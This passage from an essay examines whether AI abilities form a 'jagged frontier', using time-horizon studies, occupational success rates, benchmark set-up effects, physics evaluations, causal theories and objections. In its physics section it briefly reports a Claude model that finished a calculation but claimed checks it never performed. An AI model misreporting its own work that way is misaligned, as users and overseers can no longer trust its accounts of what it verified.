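Most attempts to order tasks use the time they take humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on software and research tasks, then worked out the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half. They call this the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It was about 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A time horizon describes the curve f but not the scatter around it, where any jaggedness would appear.

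In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes AI abilities as jagged relative to people's and expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A range of three orders of magnitude could mean a horizon of 4 minutes for one kind of work and 67 hours for another.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked at a much wider range of jobs. They asked experienced workers to mark AI answers to realistic text-based tasks from their own occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits as at least "minimally sufficient". Across all the models in their March version, the success rate p for a task that takes a person T minutes follows

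ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀T.

This gives a success rate of 69 per cent for a 10-minute task, 62 per cent for a 100-minute task and 54 per cent for a 1,000-minute task. The rate falls so slowly that knowing a task's length barely helps predict whether the model will succeed.

The type of job made more difference. Average success ranged from 47 per cent for legal work to 73 per cent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. On the overall curve, a task would have to become more than a thousand times longer to lower the success rate by that much. This is probably the best evidence of jaggedness outside physics, but workers marked answers in their own field, and lawyers may simply be stricter than repair technicians.

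A change in ranking between two models is useful evidence of uneven abilities because stretching or squeezing the scale can't produce it. Lee compares models on an index from Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics is a record. But Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering, by 167 to 164. If a single number could describe each model's ability, the same model would lead in both fields. The gaps are small, however, compared with Astra's four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

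*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of older models on 155 open-ended scientific questions, including physics questions such as how to detect a new force of nature. It counted how many different ideas each model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

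Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question for stronger models, and took this as a sign of jaggedness. But the variation would grow with the average number of ideas even if every question were equally easy for a model. Suppose a model has the same chance of producing another good idea at every step, whatever the question. If it averages m ideas, the standard deviation is √(m(m + 1)). That is about 10 for a model that averages 10 ideas, as GPT-4o roughly did, and about 35 for one that averages 35, as the best version of Claude did. An idea also needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 to count.

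### Uneven ability or a ceiling?

On the podcast, Lupsasca said that people who use GPT-5 to write email were lukewarm about it because GPT-3 could already do that. His argument is that the task left later models little room to improve.

A simple model shows how a ceiling could produce the whole effect. Let θ be a model's ability and b the difficulty of a task, and suppose the chance of success is

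p = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)).

Now suppose a new model raises θ from 3 to 5 for every kind of task. Success on an easy email with b = 0 rises from 95 to 99 per cent, while success on a physics problem with b = 5 rises from 12 to 50 per cent. The physicist sees a large improvement and the email writer sees almost none, although ability has grown by the same amount in both tasks. The email writer's failures have fallen by a factor of seven, but someone who sends 20 emails a week would notice only about one fewer bad draft a week.

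The two groups may also have been using different models. Lupsasca had GPT-5 Pro, and many of the people complaining about email probably didn't. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found a more extreme case in April 2026. Karpathy had just pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode fumbled silly questions in online videos while OpenAI's best coding agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire program. But the voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version, so the contrast was partly between two products.

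Separating the two readings would require testing the old and new models on easy and hard tasks in both writing and physics. An easy writing task might be an email, and a hard one might be a letter that persuades both sides in a dispute to accept the same settlement. If the ceiling is the explanation, the new model should improve by similar amounts in both fields, with large gains on hard tasks and small gains on easy ones. If ability is uneven, it should improve much less on hard letters than on equally hard physics. Readers would have to compare the models' letters with letters by skilled people, without knowing who wrote which. If they preferred the human letters, the models would have room to improve.

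Mertens and colleagues' data suggest models still had room to improve at ordinary office work, at least by a high standard. When the researchers counted only answers of "superior" quality, the success rate for 10-minute tasks fell from 69 to 31 per cent. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whichever standard the researchers used. In their July revision, with more than 60,000 evaluations, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. So models were still getting better at this work, but someone who only needed a passable email had little reason to notice.

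Nobody appears to have compared GPT-5 with its predecessors on email and physics in this way. Until someone does, a ceiling effect explains the podcast's story at least as well as a jagged frontier does.

### Why scores from different tests don't line up

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seems to offer clearer contrasts. It scored 100 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes when Artificial Analysis had it control a simulated humanoid robot for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*

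Astra's puzzle score changes by nearly 30 points with the set-up, so whether the model seems perfect at puzzles but mediocre with robots depends on which set-up you choose. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, explains that the adapter OpenAI used for the earlier GPT-6 Astra preserved the model's reasoning between steps. This may be closer to how people use the product, but it makes comparisons with models tested in other ways unfair.

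The 61 per cent is also uncertain. With 100 independent episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 51 to 71 per cent, a range that includes the standard puzzle score. The episodes covered only ten tasks, so Astra might have succeeded nearly every time on six and almost never on four. Above all, the percentages don't show how hard each test is for people. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve all its environments. To compare the robot result with that, you would need to know how well people do with the same simulated robot and controls.

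The choice of tasks can change the results even more. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, picked 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others such as insurance and real estate. The best model scored 12 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Neither result contradicts the 70 per cent in Mertens and colleagues' study, because the tasks and pass marks differ so much.

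Comparisons within one workplace are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines coding agents' performance in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They managed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. This large gap counts as jagged only if people find the two kinds of task about equally hard.

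Examples also go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, lists ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the puzzle test, among the more durable human advantages. People succeeded in 62 per cent of recorded attempts, while the best models scored under 5 per cent when the test was released in 2025. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to the same ARC Prize figures. The review also cites an example from the physical world, where robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of household tasks.

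### Is physics itself jagged?

The most obvious candidate in physics is the difference between short problems and whole projects. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of the TheoPhysEval problems with web access but passed only 23 per cent of its attempts at FrontierPhysics. The short problems take an expert up to about a day, while the projects took about 140 hours each, or 17.5 eight-hour days. If Astra had a 98 per cent chance of getting through each day's worth of work, it would complete

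0.98^17.5 ≈ 0.70,

or 70 per cent of the projects. On this estimate, length explains only part of the drop.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure. Without web access, Astra solved 92 per cent of the short problems, and 0.92^17.5 is 0.23, which matches its actual pass rate on the projects. A score of 49 out of 50 is statistically consistent with a true rate of 92 per cent. So the results on the short problems and the projects may well lie on one smooth curve that falls as tasks get longer.

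Physicists most often say that agents are weak at choosing what to work on, but this isn't good evidence of jaggedness either. If choosing what to work on is also the hardest part of science for people, as Lupsasca believes, agents with a smooth frontier would fail at it too.

Failures at things physicists find easy are stronger evidence of jaggedness. GPT-5.6 Sol solves most research-level problems but accepted that a material was superconducting when its electrons couldn't move. Schwartz's Claude completed a difficult calculation but reported checks it had never done. A student who made mistakes like these would probably not have got as far as the difficult part. But these are individual examples, and nobody has counted how often such failures occur at each level of difficulty.

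FrontierPhysics could provide a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed eight of the 56 tasks in all three attempts and never passed 31. You and your colleagues know roughly how much work went into the original projects, so you could plot each task's pass rate against the hours its project took. The frontier would be fairly smooth if the eight reliable passes were mostly the shortest projects, and jagged if they were scattered among the longest.

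### Possible causes

The most popular explanation is that companies train models on tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In posts that Willison quotes, Karpathy says this works best when the model can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic mark for each. The Decoder adds that writing and consulting lack a similarly clear test, so progress there is smaller and harder to measure.

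This fits physics quite well. An integral meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, while choosing a research topic meets none. But agents can fail even when a program can check the answer. OpenAI's agents mostly got the inference code wrong, though it can presumably be tested too, at least in part.

Karpathy's other reason is that businesses pay for coding, so AI companies put most of their effort into it. That can't directly explain success with black holes, because there is little commercial demand for finding the symmetries of a wave equation. AI's performance in physics more likely benefited from training on mathematics and code.

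Memory is another possible cause. A model that has absorbed the literature will do well on topics with plenty of it, including problems that people find hard because there is so much to read. But it may do badly on an easy problem with an unfamiliar twist. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from a 2025 study by Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

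The harness and the length of a task also matter. A better harness can remove a failure without any change to the model, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, so part of the jaggedness may come from the software around the model. Longer tasks are harder for people too, so length alone produces a smooth decline in performance. It produces jaggedness only where it affects people and models differently, for example if a person remembers a convention for weeks and an agent forgets it after an hour.

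Two theoretical papers investigate deeper causes of uneven AI abilities. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) treat training as a limited amount of optimization effort spread unevenly over different skills. They prove that if the effort stays concentrated, the gains must be uneven too. Their theory also predicts that unevenness early in training should indicate which skills will end up weak, and that training aimed at a neglected skill can revive it. AI companies have the records to test both predictions.

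*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small network had to predict what would appear on the next board in a series. To do this, it had to add up some of the numbers on the current board and remember a setting from earlier ones. It learned to do the sums well enough for many boards but not all, which explained some of its wrong predictions. Researchers can't trace failures this way in a large model because they rarely know which intermediate results a task needs.

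All these causes can operate at once, and researchers can't separate them from a list of scores. They would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the same model the same problem in two harnesses, or by comparing equally hard problems with and without a published solution.

### Objections to the idea

A personal blog post, also called *Jagged intelligence*, points out that human abilities are uneven too. The definition hides this because it ranks tasks by how hard they are for people. If it ranked them by difficulty for a language model, people would look jagged, because they are good at recognising a friend's walk but terrible at recalling a 1950s Norwegian maths paper.

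The objection is correct, but jaggedness is still a useful idea because it measures how badly our usual assumptions about ability fail when we apply them to models. People constantly judge one another's abilities from small samples. A physicist who sees a student derive a difficult result can reasonably assume that the student also knows not to invent coefficients. That assumption is supported by experience with thousands of students, which doesn't carry over to models.

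Some of the unevenness also came from faulty tests. A model that can solve every question in two tests will score 100 per cent on one and 60 per cent on the other if 40 per cent of the answers in the second key are wrong. In physics, the Yale audit narrowed the range of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on six benchmarks from 13–83 per cent to 79–95 per cent, which removed much of the apparent jaggedness. But some failures remained after the experts had corrected the questions, including simple ones such as the electrons that couldn't move. Faulty answer keys also can't explain why consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it, because every group had the same question and the same key.

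The most serious objection to the claim that AI has a jagged frontier is that no score could prove it wrong. If a model does well at one task and badly at another, people can say the frontier is jagged, and if the model later does well at both, they can say the frontier has moved.

This is true of the phrase as people often use it, but not once researchers choose the tasks, measure their difficulty for people, and say how much scatter they expect from chance, all before they run the model. The results could then show a smooth curve. Mertens and colleagues came fairly close to this. They set out two patterns of progress, one in which AI suddenly masters a narrow band of tasks and one in which it gradually improves on nearly everything, and their data favoured the second. Such tests are becoming harder to run for the most difficult work, partly because somebody has to time people on tasks that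 take weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What to infer from one impressive result

With a smooth frontier, an AI's success on a hard problem would be good evidence that it could solve easier ones, just as someone who can lift 100 kilograms can lift 50. With a jagged frontier, that success is mainly evidence about similar problems, so Lupsasca's result is better evidence about similar equations than about numerical papers, even ones a student would find easier.

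Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge that is firm at its pylons and sags between them. Suppose the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20 per cent of the way on short gaps and 80 per cent on long ones. The average gap they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

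In the same way, users can run into a model's weaknesses more often than its average score suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80 per cent of the crossing on the longer gaps. Gans concludes that larger models become more reliable without becoming less jagged.

That conclusion depends on his assumption that new knowledge is spread over the bridge in the same irregular way as the old. If engineers put new pylons in the middle of the 8-metre gaps, the gaps become 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the bridge is both safer and more even. AI companies try to do this when they train on known failures, but they can't fix the ones they haven't found.

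Success stories are biased in the opposite direction from the experience of Gans's traveller, because they come from the tasks AI does most reliably. If a physicist tries ten problems and reports only the one that worked, the report is valuable to anyone with a similar problem but doesn't show how large the gaps in the AI's abilities are. A single silly failure is just as unrepresentative, since a model that can't count the letters in a word might still prove a theorem.

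Gans also shows that a user who can tell where a model is reliable may benefit from one that would be too risky to use blindly. Learning this takes time, and he finds that it takes longer when tasks vary in many ways at once, as they do in research. A physicist can start by giving an agent a dozen problems they have already solved in their own subfield, including a few easy ones, and running each several times. This would take a day or two and would be a better guide to the next calculation than Lupsasca's half-hour trial on a black hole problem.
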